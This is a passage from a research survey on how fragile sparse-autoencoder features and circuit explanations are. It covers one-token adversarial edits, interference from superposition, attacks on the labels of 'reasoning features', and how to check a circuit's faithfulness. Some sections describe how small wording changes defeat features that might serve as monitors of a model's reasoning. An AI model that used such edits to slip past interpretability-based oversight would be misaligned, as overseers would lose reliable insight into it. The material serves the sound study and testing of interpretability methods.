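| Swap a word | "Olivia" for "Maya" | 13% |
| Add punctuation | A comma after "tickets" | 19% |
| Add an instruction | "Restate and answer this same request:" | 45% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | "The office window was closed before lunch." | 47% |
| Add a format label | "Prompt:" | 48% |
| Add a distracting task | A note to ignore, about bicycles | 49% |

An irrelevant sentence at the start switches off nearly half of the active features, even though all the original words remain. The attacks switch off more, but the gap is smaller than a comparison with synonyms alone would suggest. Swapping a word had less effect here than in the synonym test, perhaps because Mei and Ma read the features within the sentence, while Li and colleagues read them where the model summarizes the sentence.

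Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested an edit whose expected effect is clearer. They compared the features on a noun, such as "shovel" in "This is a shovel", before and after adding one to five adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the noun should keep its features and perhaps gain some. Instead, it typically lost between 20% and 60% of them, and the first adjective usually caused the largest drop.

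Some of this loss may be legitimate. A feature on "shovel" might respond to a noun directly after "a", so it should switch off when "yellow" comes between them. That would also help explain why the first adjective matters most. But such features are unlikely to make up half of a noun's features.

### Does a one-token edit preserve the meaning?

The attacks show that similar meanings can have different features only if the edited text still means nearly the same thing. Li and colleagues state this as an assumption about the edit distance $d_x$ between any two texts $x$ and $x'$ with meanings $c$ and $c'$:

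$$L_1\, d_x(x, x') \le d_c(c, c') \le L_2\, d_x(x, x').$$

Both halves are doubtful. A single edit, such as adding "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning, so $L_2$ has to be large, and a single edit then doesn't guarantee a similar meaning. $L_1$ has to be close to zero because a thorough paraphrase changes many tokens but hardly any of the meaning. A large edit distance therefore doesn't guarantee a different meaning.

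The edits can also change what the text is about, which is a more serious problem. "UITableView" is part of Apple's toolkit for building apps, so a headline that contains it is partly about programming, and an accurate SAE should respond with new features. These compete with the original features for places in the same list, so they can lower the overlap even if every original feature is as active as before. If 15 new features enter a list of 50, they displace 15 original ones and the overlap falls to 70%. A drop to 20% this way would take 40 new features, which seems a lot for one word, so some original features probably did weaken.

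Changes in meaning may also explain some of the targeted results. El Guerrouj is a runner, and "defenses" is a common word in sports reports, so the edited headline about Federated may have become more like a sports headline. In another example, the Portuguese word "atividade" ("activity") raised the overlap between fragments of two film reviews from 29.2% to 67.3%, with no apparent link in meaning.

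As a control, Li and colleagues checked whether the attacks had also changed the model's own representation. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations, to detect the broad category of each text, such as whether a headline is about business. Each probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On 600 attacked texts per probe, the share of texts in which the probe missed the category rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The model's summaries of the attacked texts also rarely mentioned the new token.

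The probes are too coarse to show whether the input change altered what the model's activations represent. "Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views" is still about business, and a probe for business would give the same output whether or not the activations now represent programming as well. The control also compares one broad concept in the model's activations with dozens of specific features in the SAE. It would be fairer to train the same probe on the SAE features and see whether it does worse.

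Mei and Ma ran a similar test with their harmless edits. They trained classifiers on SAE features from Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 to recognise harmful requests. Under all six kinds of edit, a classifier still had a better than 90% chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one, although 4.2% to 9.5% of its decisions changed. SAE features can therefore preserve a broad concept even when many individual features switch off. Whether they would also preserve it under adversarial edits is an open question.

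The best evidence against the features comes from a smaller experiment that does not depend on the topic of the text. Li and colleagues took a feature that responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell" from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. It was highly active on "hurled" in a sentence about a man who threw a radio at a post despite several stab wounds. When they changed "stabbed several times" to "stabbed Mesozoic times", the feature switched off at "hurled". The man still hurls the radio, so the change gives no reason for this feature to disappear, though the strange phrase may well justify activating other features. They show this for only two features and give no success rate.

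Even a clear failure of this kind does not show whether the SAE or the model is responsible. In the small language model Pythia, Mei and Ma stopped later tokens from attending to the irrelevant sentence, and the change in the most responsive features shrank to about 5.5% of its original size. So most of the change came from information that the model itself had moved from that sentence to later tokens. Bolik and colleagues found that overlap between feature sets follows the similarity of the model's own activations much better than human judgements of how typical an example is of its category. If the activations themselves change in ways that people would not expect, an SAE can describe them accurately and still be a poor guide to meaning, and better SAE training would not fix that.

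### Interference between features in superposition

One possible cause is superposition, the partial overlap of feature directions in a network. Llama 3 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions at each position, but the SAE in this study has about 131,000 features. Only 4,096 directions can be at right angles to each other in that space, so many feature directions must partly overlap.

Suppose each feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1. Measuring the activations $h$ along the direction of feature $j$ gives

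$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from other features, which is usually small because few features are active at once and their effects partly cancel. But an adversary can look for a combination whose effects add up. If an edit activates 40 new features, each with a strength of 3 and an overlap of −0.05 with feature $j$, the reading falls by 6, which would hide a feature whose own activation is 5.

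*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in small networks. The input lists the evidence for each of several classes, and the network has to name the class with the most evidence. The information passes through a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. The right answer follows directly from the input, so the experimenters can check whether an edit has changed it, something the work on language did not do.

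A three-class network with two dimensions shows how such an attack works. Let the class directions be

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = (0, 1), \qquad v_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, -1).$$

The network adds up these directions, weighted by the evidence, and scores each class by how far the sum points in its direction. With evidence of 0.5 for class 1, 0.6 for class 2 and none for class 3, the scores are 0.50, 0.60 and −0.07, so the network correctly outputs class 2. If the evidence for class 3 increases to 0.1, the right answer is still class 2, but the scores become 0.57, 0.53 and 0.03, and the network outputs class 1. The evidence for class 3 interferes with the other two scores, raising the first and lowering the second. If $v_3$ had been $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the same increase would have raised both equally.

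In general, the most efficient way to favour class $k$ over class $j$ is to change each input in proportion to

$$v_i \cdot (w_k - w_j),$$

where $v_i$ is the direction that input $i$ adds and $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the directions the network uses to score the two classes. The attacks that gradient search found were very close to this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts found no successful attack. With two dimensions, the network's accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight.

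The same account explains why attacks transfer between models. Two networks whose feature directions differ only by a rotation have the same overlaps between features, and so the same weaknesses. When Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on strongly correlated inputs, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way and 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the inputs were uncorrelated. Language models learn from similar text, which may be why some of the attacks on SAE features transferred between models.

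The evidence is more mixed for realistic networks. In ten-class image classifiers, interference predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes well when the last layer before the output had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) and poorly when it had ten (0.16). Widening the layer reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12 but raised accuracy under attack only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The attacks must have exploited some other weakness, perhaps interference in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for such attacks but not necessary.

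In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) compared image models that resist attacks with models that don't. The vulnerable models had about twice as much interference, and attacked images activated many interfering features at once. Neither this paper nor the one by Stevinson and colleagues shows that interference caused the changes Li and colleagues found. Stevinson and colleagues looked at SAE features only in a preliminary appendix, and those features came from an image model.

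### Features near the cut-off

Bolik and colleagues tested whether interference could explain why nouns lose features. They simulated it by adding other feature directions to the model's activations, and concluded that interference alone is unlikely to explain how many features disappear, or which ones. In Gemma 3 270M, they looked at lost features that had been active in earlier layers. On the noun, about 80% of these had values close to zero before the SAE applied its threshold. If other features were pushing them down, the values might be strongly negative, but few were. But the pattern varied between models, and in Mistral 7B nearly all of these features had negative values.

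A simpler explanation is that many features are only just active on the original text. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked which features stayed active in TopK SAEs, where only the $k$ highest-scoring features can be active at once. In a wide SAE for GPT-2, common features stayed active about 96% of the time, but rare features only about 59%. A feature's distance from the cut-off for being active mattered most. Features closest to the cut-off dropped out in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

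This fits the synonym test, in which part of the list changed but the strongest features stayed on. It fits the attacks less well, because the feature that fell from 4th place to 1,247th in the Colgate headline was far from the cut-off. The new token must have changed the activations substantially, either through interference or because the model read the headline differently.

The cut-off also creates a conflict between accurate reconstruction and stable features. When Huang and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 128, the SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately, but the survival rate of rare features fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error can therefore favour one with less stable features. Huang and colleagues also added a training objective that keeps active features ranked above their closest competitors when the wording changes. This raised the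 survival rate of rare features by 8.83 percentage points with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. They tested the objective on paraphrases, not on tokens that a search had chosen to disrupt the features most.

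## Counterexamples to what a feature is said to mean

One-token attacks can show that a feature is unstable without anyone deciding what the feature means. But most people who use SAE features rely on their labels, and a label can be wrong even if the feature is stable. If a label is read strictly, a single text can refute it, either as a false positive, where the feature fires when the concept is absent, or as a false negative, where the concept is present but the feature does not fire.

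Labellers usually see only passages that strongly activate the feature, which makes both false positives and false negatives hard to find. None of these passages can be a false negative. Some could be false positives, but these are easy to miss because a labeller can usually find some description that covers a handful of passages. To find false negatives, the tester has to choose texts by their content instead of by the feature's activation.

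Researchers noticed the problem before SAEs became common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT. It found that seemingly consistent patterns could be illusory, partly because common text collections cover only narrow slices of possible English, and recommended using several datasets. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. It checked whether each neuron fired on all and only the texts that referred to the labelled concept, and whether intervening on the neuron had the effect that the label implied. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the interventions showed little or no such effect.

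### Labels and near misses

A label can score well despite many errors if it is tested only on easy passages. Suppose a feature fires only on contracts, but its label is "legal text". A scorer gets 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 that don't, and predicts that the feature is active whenever a passage is legal text. If the inactive passages are random, perhaps one of the 50 is a statute or a court judgment, so the label makes one mistake. If they are chosen to resemble contracts, perhaps 25 are legal text, so it makes 25 mistakes. Each mistake is a false negative by the feature, which is inactive even though the passage is legal text.

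A common score is the AUROC, the chance that the scorer ranks a random active passage above a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. In this example, the same label and feature score 0.99 when the inactive passages are random and 0.75 when they are near misses.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this difference in eight models. One language model wrote a one-sentence label for each of 100 randomly chosen features per SAE, and another used the label to predict which passages would activate the feature. The harder version of the test used near misses, which are inactive passages on which a feature with a similar direction fires. The average AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.68 when Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral scored them, and from 0.76 to 0.68 when they swapped roles, with a drop in every model. Since guessing scores 0.5, near misses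 removed roughly 30–40% of the labels' apparent advantage over guessing. These passages came from ordinary Wikipedia text, so a deliberate search would probably lower the scores further.

The features that look most important can have the worst labels. In GPT-2, labels that Qwen wrote for the 100 features whose removal did the most damage scored 0.47 on random passages, slightly worse than guessing. Many of these features depend on the random start of training. When Delisle and Tan trained a second SAE from a different start, about 47 of the first one's top 50 features had no match in it. A single direction accounts for about 97% of the variance in these activations, and each SAE reconstructs it from a different set of features. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training, the labels of the top features scored 0.73. A counterexample to a feature's label may be uninformative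 about the model if the feature does not recur in a second SAE, so it is worth checking for recurrence before attacking the label.

A low score also doesn't show whether the label or the feature is at fault. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *DECODE*. The model that wrote the label may have missed a shared word form or topic, which a better label would fix. Or the SAE may have split one concept between two features with no clear boundary, or produced a feature with no coherent pattern. In either case, a search would find counterexamples to any short label. Near misses taken from a similar feature's passages are especially likely to expose an arbitrary split. Kim and colleagues also warn that language models usually both write and score the labels, so errors the models share can go unnoticed. They recommend comparing labels from several models and having people inspect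 the doubtful ones.

### Choosing candidate reasoning features

The most thorough attack on a group of labels concerns features that seem to represent reasoning. Several research groups had found such features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on other text. But step-by-step solutions also have their own style, with more words such as "wait", "but" and "let", and a feature that detects one of these words would pass the same comparison. Ma and colleagues therefore required a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

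1. It activates reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
2. It does not activate on text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore". A violation is a false positive.
3. Its activation stays stable under paraphrases that keep the logic and change the wording. A violation is a false negative.

To find candidates, they compared 1,000 reasoning passages with 1,000 passages from the Pile, each up to 64 tokens long. The reasoning passages came either from worked mathematics problems or from answers to general questions. For each feature, they recorded the highest activation in each passage and calculated Cohen's $d$,

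$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s},$$

where the numerator is the difference between the average activations and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. The 100 features with the largest $d$ became the candidates for that configuration, meaning one combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. The main experiments had 14 configurations, using Gemma 3 and a Llama model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Another six used Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and two repeated one configuration with other ways of ranking the features, for a total of 22.

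Even without an adversary, the candidates were not very good at detecting reasoning. In the two configurations with other rankings, a random reasoning passage had only about a 67% chance of activating a candidate more strongly than a random Pile passage, which hardly meets the first criterion. The candidates also depended heavily on the dataset. For the Gemma 3 models, the mathematics problems and the general questions shared only 11 to 32 of their 100 candidates at each layer. Different kinds of reasoning may well use different features, but we would also expect low overlap if many candidates detect the style of a particular dataset.

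### Injecting tokens into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues first looked for false positives by inserting the tokens that most strongly activated a feature into Pile passages. In the simplest version they added three tokens, at the start or spread through the passage. Other versions inserted pairs or triples of tokens that often occur together. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and kept the largest effect from eight versions. These are the results for the 1,400 candidates in the main experiments:

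| Largest effect of injection | Share of candidates |
|---|---|
| Large ($d$ of at least 0.8) | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% |
| Negligible | 26% |

According to the paper's abstract, 45–90% of candidates activated after injection, depending on which of the 22 configurations was used. That range fits only the 14 main configurations. Across all 22, the range is 43–96%.

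The figure also counts small effects, which are weak evidence of a false positive. If activations followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 would mean an altered passage activated the feature more strongly than an unaltered one only 56% of the time. If only large effects are counted, the figure is 23–66% in the main experiments and as low as 1% for Gemma 2 2B. A feature that detected reasoning might respond slightly to "therefore", since the word is some evidence of reasoning. The problem is more serious if a few tokens activate the feature as strongly as real reasoning does.

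In one configuration, injected tokens activated some candidate features very strongly in some passages, but typical activation stayed well below the level for reasoning text. Injection raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text.

### Attacking the remaining features

Injection had a negligible effect on 364 of the 1,400 candidates. Ma and colleagues attacked 248 of these with a language model, which wrote texts containing no reasoning to activate each feature and paraphrased reasoning passages to silence it. The model classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence for 236. The 126 attacks in the other eight configurations had the same outcome.

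These examples come from one layer of Gemma 3 4B:

| Reasoning that activates the feature | Text meant to contain no reasoning that also activates it | Paraphrase that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| "So, the operation I need to perform is subtraction" | "I first comprehensively stocked the break room with fresh coffee beans" | "Solving the sticker problem requires basic arithmetic" |
| "I can first multiply 63 by 4" | "I need to wrap the plates separately" | "Large number multiplication gets simpler with patterns like powers of ten" |
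| "I need to break down what factors might affect that performance" | "To critique this novel effectively, I need to formulate a structured approach" | "Defining 'accuracy' in the context of AI serves as the starting point" |

The coffee bean example is a convincing false positive because stocking a break room involves no reasoning in any ordinary sense. The example about critiquing a novel is less convincing, since planning a critique step by step is arguably reasoning.

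A more general problem is that many of the paraphrases replace a person working something out with a finished statement. The one about large numbers seems to drop the calculation and keep only general advice. A feature that tracks the process of working something out could reasonably be inactive on these texts.

The attacks also produced new labels. For example, the first feature in the table supposedly detects a first-person template with words such as "effectively" and "thoroughly". This label seems more accurate than "reasoning", but it is also a claim about all text, and nobody has attacked it yet.

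Ma and colleagues also tried amplifying three candidate features in Gemma 3 12B. They describe the effects on accuracy as minimal changes or degradations, but amplifying one feature cut the score on a set of science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. They added twice the feature's maximum activation, which may simply have disrupted the model, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the features represent.

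### Why a sparse code might keep the cue word

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to pick up cue words. They model the activation vector for a reasoning passage as

$$h = a v_1 + b g.$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue, such as the word "wait", that appears with the same strength $a$ in every passage. The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between passages, such as the phrasing and the choice of steps. It is random and spreads evenly over $k - 1$ other directions, so its component along each one has a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$.

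The sparse code minimises the same kind of loss as a basic SAE, with $\lambda$ as the weight on sparsity. When the directions are at right angles, the solution is simple: each coefficient shrinks by $\lambda/2$, and any coefficient smaller than that becomes zero. The cue loses a little of its size, but the varied part consists of many small coefficients, and most of them disappear. With $u = \lambda\sqrt{k-1}/(2b)$, the expected squared size of what remains of the varied part is at most

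$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\, \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},$$

which shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows.

For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, so that the cue and the varied part start with the same expected squared size. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its squared size. The varied part keeps about 15% of its own if it spreads over 25 directions, about 1% for 100 directions, and less than 0.001% for 400. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs.

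The model is highly idealised. It assumes that the SAE has already learned exactly the right directions, all at right angles to each other, and it leaves out training. Real SAEs have many more features than dimensions and could learn separate features for common kinds of reasoning steps.

More importantly, the theorem assumes that reasoning has no stable direction. The mathematics doesn't require $v_1$ to represent a word. If all reasoning passages shared a direction that represented reasoning, the sparse code would keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". So the theorem shows that a sparse code loses reasoning content if that content is spread thinly over many directions, but it doesn't show that language models represent reasoning this way. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments.

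### Are the criteria too strict?

Perhaps no single feature could meet these criteria. "Reasoning" includes arithmetic, planning and deduction, and a model may have no single variable for all of it. The neuron labels written by GPT-4 already fell short of the "all and only" standard, even though many of them presumably described much narrower concepts. Ma and colleagues accept that information about reasoning could be spread over many features, or that one feature could respond to both reasoning and style, and their results don't rule out either possibility.

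The attack is also a strict test, because it needs only three successes in up to 50 attempts at each kind of error. If a feature had an independent 10% chance of responding wrongly to each of the attacker's texts of one kind, it would have an 89% chance of failing on that kind.

This can't explain most of the results. Of the features for which the paper gives a number of rounds, three-quarters failed within two rounds, which is at most ten attempts of each kind. A feature with a 10% error rate would have only a 7% chance of making at least three errors in ten attempts. Most of the features must therefore have been wrong on a much larger share of the attacker's texts, although the disputed examples make the exact share uncertain.

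How strict the criteria should be depends on what the label is for. A feature that usually responds to reasoning is good enough to suggest where a researcher might look next. A monitor that treats one feature as proof that a model is or isn't reasoning needs something close to the strict standard, because the model's wording could change. The original label, "reasoning feature", sounds like a strict claim, and Ma and colleagues give good reasons to reject it for nearly all the candidates they attacked.

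The study would be more informative with a positive control that applied the same attack to features with well-supported labels, such as features for a particular programming language. If the attack also defeated those features, its success on reasoning features would be weaker evidence about reasoning in particular. If it failed, that would show that a good label can withstand the attack.

### Predicting what a change to the prompt will do

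A label describes one feature, but users often want to know why a model did something. Explanations of a model's behavior also imply predictions, which Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) test in *Would This Change Your Answer?* by editing the prompt and running the model again.

In one example, a short piece of code defines a function `randomNum(max, min)`. Gemma 3 27B gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, although the code returns values from 2 to 11. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names may have caused the error. When an investigating agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. If the error had persisted, the edited prompt would have been a counterexample to this explanation.

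Karvonen and colleagues automated this process. An agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, at a total cost of about $1–2. They then turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit changes the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points. They discard the cases in between, along with behaviour that changes erratically after trivial edits, so the test covers only fairly clear causes.

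They used these claims to test three interpretability tools, including SAEs. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the SAE test, it could also request, up to five times, the labels of the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens. The labels did not improve its predictions for either of the two models tested. The other two tools, which describe activations in words or answer questions about them, did not help either. The result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

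The labels may still be accurate, since a label can correctly report that a passage mentions parameter names without indicating that those names caused the error. Karvonen and colleagues checked how often the tool that describes activations in words identifies such causes. Among claims whose edit changed the behaviour, its output included the causal link only 0.6% of the time. The transcript already contains most of the concepts, so a list of active concepts adds little to it.

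The test did not let the predictor intervene on the model, since that would be close to running the experiment it had to predict. Tools that trace causes through a circuit might therefore do better than tools that only read activations. Tools that read activations had helped in earlier tests on models with deliberately implanted habits, where a strange concept in the activations could reveal the habit. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already visible in the prompt.

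Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write explanations of their own behaviour. For unfamiliar cases, these explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident but often wrong claims about the effects of specific edits. A detailed explanation is easier to refute than a vague one, but it can mislead readers who trust it without running the edit.

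### Agents that propose and refute accounts of components

Language model agents can also test explanations of a model's internal parts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to explain each component of a given circuit. The agent observes the component's activity, proposes a hypothesis, and designs an intervention to test it. If the result refutes the hypothesis, the agent proposes another, up to a limit of three.

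They tried it on 84 small transformers whose circuits implement known programs, so the true role of each of the 163 components is known. The agent had to assign each component one of five general roles, describe what it does, and infer the task of the whole circuit:

| Model running the agent | Correct role | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code that ran without errors | Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) |
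|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because always choosing the most common role would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best agent scored only 0.59. The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but the agents later planned tests that did not address the whole hypothesis or wrote code that failed. Newer models probably make fewer coding errors, but a weak test plan is harder to notice because the code still runs and returns an answer.

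Removing the testing stage lowered the share of correctly identified tasks by 1 to 14 percentage points. But an agent can name the right task without testing anything. On a subset of 31 circuits, Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code the same information but no fixed procedure, and it identified as many tasks as the fixed procedure did. It intervened on the model for only 15 of the circuits. For four, it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model.

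The difference between correlation and cause mattered more in Llama 3 8B, a naturally trained model. Its circuit for adding three numbers has ten components, some of which carry signals related to the answer but have little effect on it. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's, even though Gemini had identified the most tasks in the small transformers. Gemini often treated a signal that correlated with the answer as a cause of it.

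These agents test their hypotheses, but they do not search for the inputs most likely to refute them. In one case, the component checked whether each word was on a list of spam keywords. The agent hypothesized that the component combined information from earlier words, and planned to disable part of it to see whether performance dropped. A drop would have been consistent with both the agent's hypothesis and the correct explanation. A better test would change the earlier words while keeping the current word fixed. The component's output could change if the agent were right, but would stay the same if the component only checked the current word against the list.

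## Deciding whether a counterexample refutes the mechanism

A disagreement above the tolerance shows that the claim is false as stated. But a claim about a circuit combines an account of the mechanism with a scope, a score and a kind of ablation, and the account may be right even if one of the others was badly chosen. Before revising the account, the tester should find out what caused the disagreement. These are the usual causes, with the cheapest checks first:

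| Possible cause | Check | Verdict if the check confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The input is outside the scope | Compare it with the scope fixed before the search | The claim stands |
| The model itself behaves differently on this input | Run the intact model on the input and on close variants | The claim fails if the mechanism did not predict the change |
| The score divides by a number near zero | Look at the gap before the division | Only the undivided gap counts |
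| The gap is within sampling noise | Resample the test prompts and try fresh ones | No verdict without more data |
| The ablation put the network in an unnatural state | Use other corrupted inputs and other kinds of ablation | The claim about the ablated circuit fails, but the account may survive |
| The circuit leaves out something that matters | Restore the omitted parts | The circuit is incomplete |

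### The scope and the intact model

If the researcher wrote down the claim's scope before the search, checking whether a counterexample falls within it takes no computation. The researcher then runs the intact model and compares it with the circuit, since the two can disagree because the input changed the model's output but not the circuit's. This happened on the IOI prompts that repeated Mary's name. The model was responding to something the circuit leaves out, so the disagreement counts against the mechanism.

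Inputs that the model gets wrong are harder to classify, and researchers often exclude them. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) kept only prompts that the model answered correctly by a clear margin. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested each model only on tasks it performed reasonably well. Excluding errors is fair if the claim is about how the model reaches right answers and the researcher said so beforehand. It makes less sense for an explanation that a monitor will rely on.

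### Scores that divide by a number near zero

Many faithfulness scores divide the circuit's effect by the model's. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, define unfaithfulness as

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_C}{Q_M}\right| = \frac{|Q_M - Q_C|}{|Q_M|},$$

where $Q_M$ is how much the model's score changes between the corrupted and the clean input, and $Q_C$ is the same change for the circuit. Suppose the score is a difference in probability. If $Q_M$ is 0.01 and $Q_C$ is 0.21, unfaithfulness is 20. If $Q_M$ is 0.9 and $Q_C$ is 0.5, it is only 0.44, although the gap is twice as large.

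Wu and colleagues found this pattern in real circuits. On a task where GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs, most prompts had low unfaithfulness but one reached 20. The extreme scores usually came from prompts where the model's own effect was close to zero, whereas the gap before division tended to be larger on prompts where the model's effect was large. A search that maximises the ratio will therefore tend to find the wrong inputs. KL divergence and the plain difference in logits avoid this problem.

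Dividing by a small number is only part of the explanation. When the model's effect is small, the most important connections contribute much less than usual while the minor ones contribute about the same, so the connections that the circuit leaves out make up a larger share of the total.

Wu and colleagues call the variation between prompts largely benign. That is a fair description of the ratio, but a small denominator does not make the gap between circuit and model acceptable. In the example above, the circuit produces an effect of 0.21 and the model almost none, so with a tolerance of 0.1 the prompt is still a counterexample.

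The same problem can distort an average. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%, but averaging the two prompts' ratios gives 288%. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit, whose published score of 87% came from dividing the averages, also scores substantially higher when the ratios are averaged instead.

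### Noise in scores for groups of inputs

A single disagreement has no sampling noise, because the same prompt and corrupted input give the same output every time, apart from rounding. Sampling noise matters when the claim is about a group of inputs, such as a claim that a circuit does worse on one wording than on another.

Rai and colleagues measured how large a difference in faithfulness must be to exceed sampling noise. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and extracted a circuit for each variant. To find a variant's noise floor, they drew two random resamples of its 200 test prompts, scored the same circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, but floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9.

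They then tested whether the circuit $C_i$ from one variant works on the test prompts $D_j$ of another. If $f$ is faithfulness and $\epsilon$ is the noise floor, the transfer fails when

$$f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j) > \max(\epsilon_i, \epsilon_j).$$

Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither, so transfer failed in 100 of 272 directions. Chance alone would produce roughly seven failures, since a noise floor at the 95th percentile leaves 2.5% of differences above it on each side. Rai and colleagues dropped one further pair because the denominator of its score was almost zero, which pushed its noise floor to about 122 points.

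These floors account for the choice of test prompts but not the choice of circuit. Running the extraction again can give quite different connections. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits extracted from words of similar frequency. The circuits still performed almost equally well on each other's test data, so their different connections had little effect on average accuracy, but they could have a large effect on a single difficult input.

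A search adds another kind of bias because it selects extreme cases. The tester should therefore check whether any pattern among the worst prompts also holds on new ones.

### Ablation and unnatural activations

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to cut whole components or single connections
- what value to substitute
- which token positions to change
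- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

For the IOI circuit, cutting single connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position lowered the score further. The version closest to the published claim, which cuts single connections at the stated positions, gave a median score well over 100%. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean, and the original study used only about seven per template.

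These differences arise partly because substituted values can carry information of their own. Miller and colleagues tested a model that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used resample ablation, it was never right, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the model gave that athlete's sport.

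Ablation can also remove something the claim was never meant to explain. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character. Resample ablation preserves this information because positions are the same in every input, but zero ablation destroys it. Whether the correct circuit includes the connection therefore depends on the ablation, and Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task.

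Trying several corrupted inputs helps separate these causes. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list one docstring prompt with three corrupted inputs. The model's answer is `port`, but the circuit's is `port`, `file` or `item`, depending on the corrupted input. The answer `file` leaked in from the corrupted input. But `item` is a later argument of the original function and doesn't appear in the corrupted input, so leakage can't explain it.

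Even if every substituted value is natural, the combination may not be. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. Resample ablation combines values in a similar way when a component receives part of its input from the clean run and part from the corrupted run.

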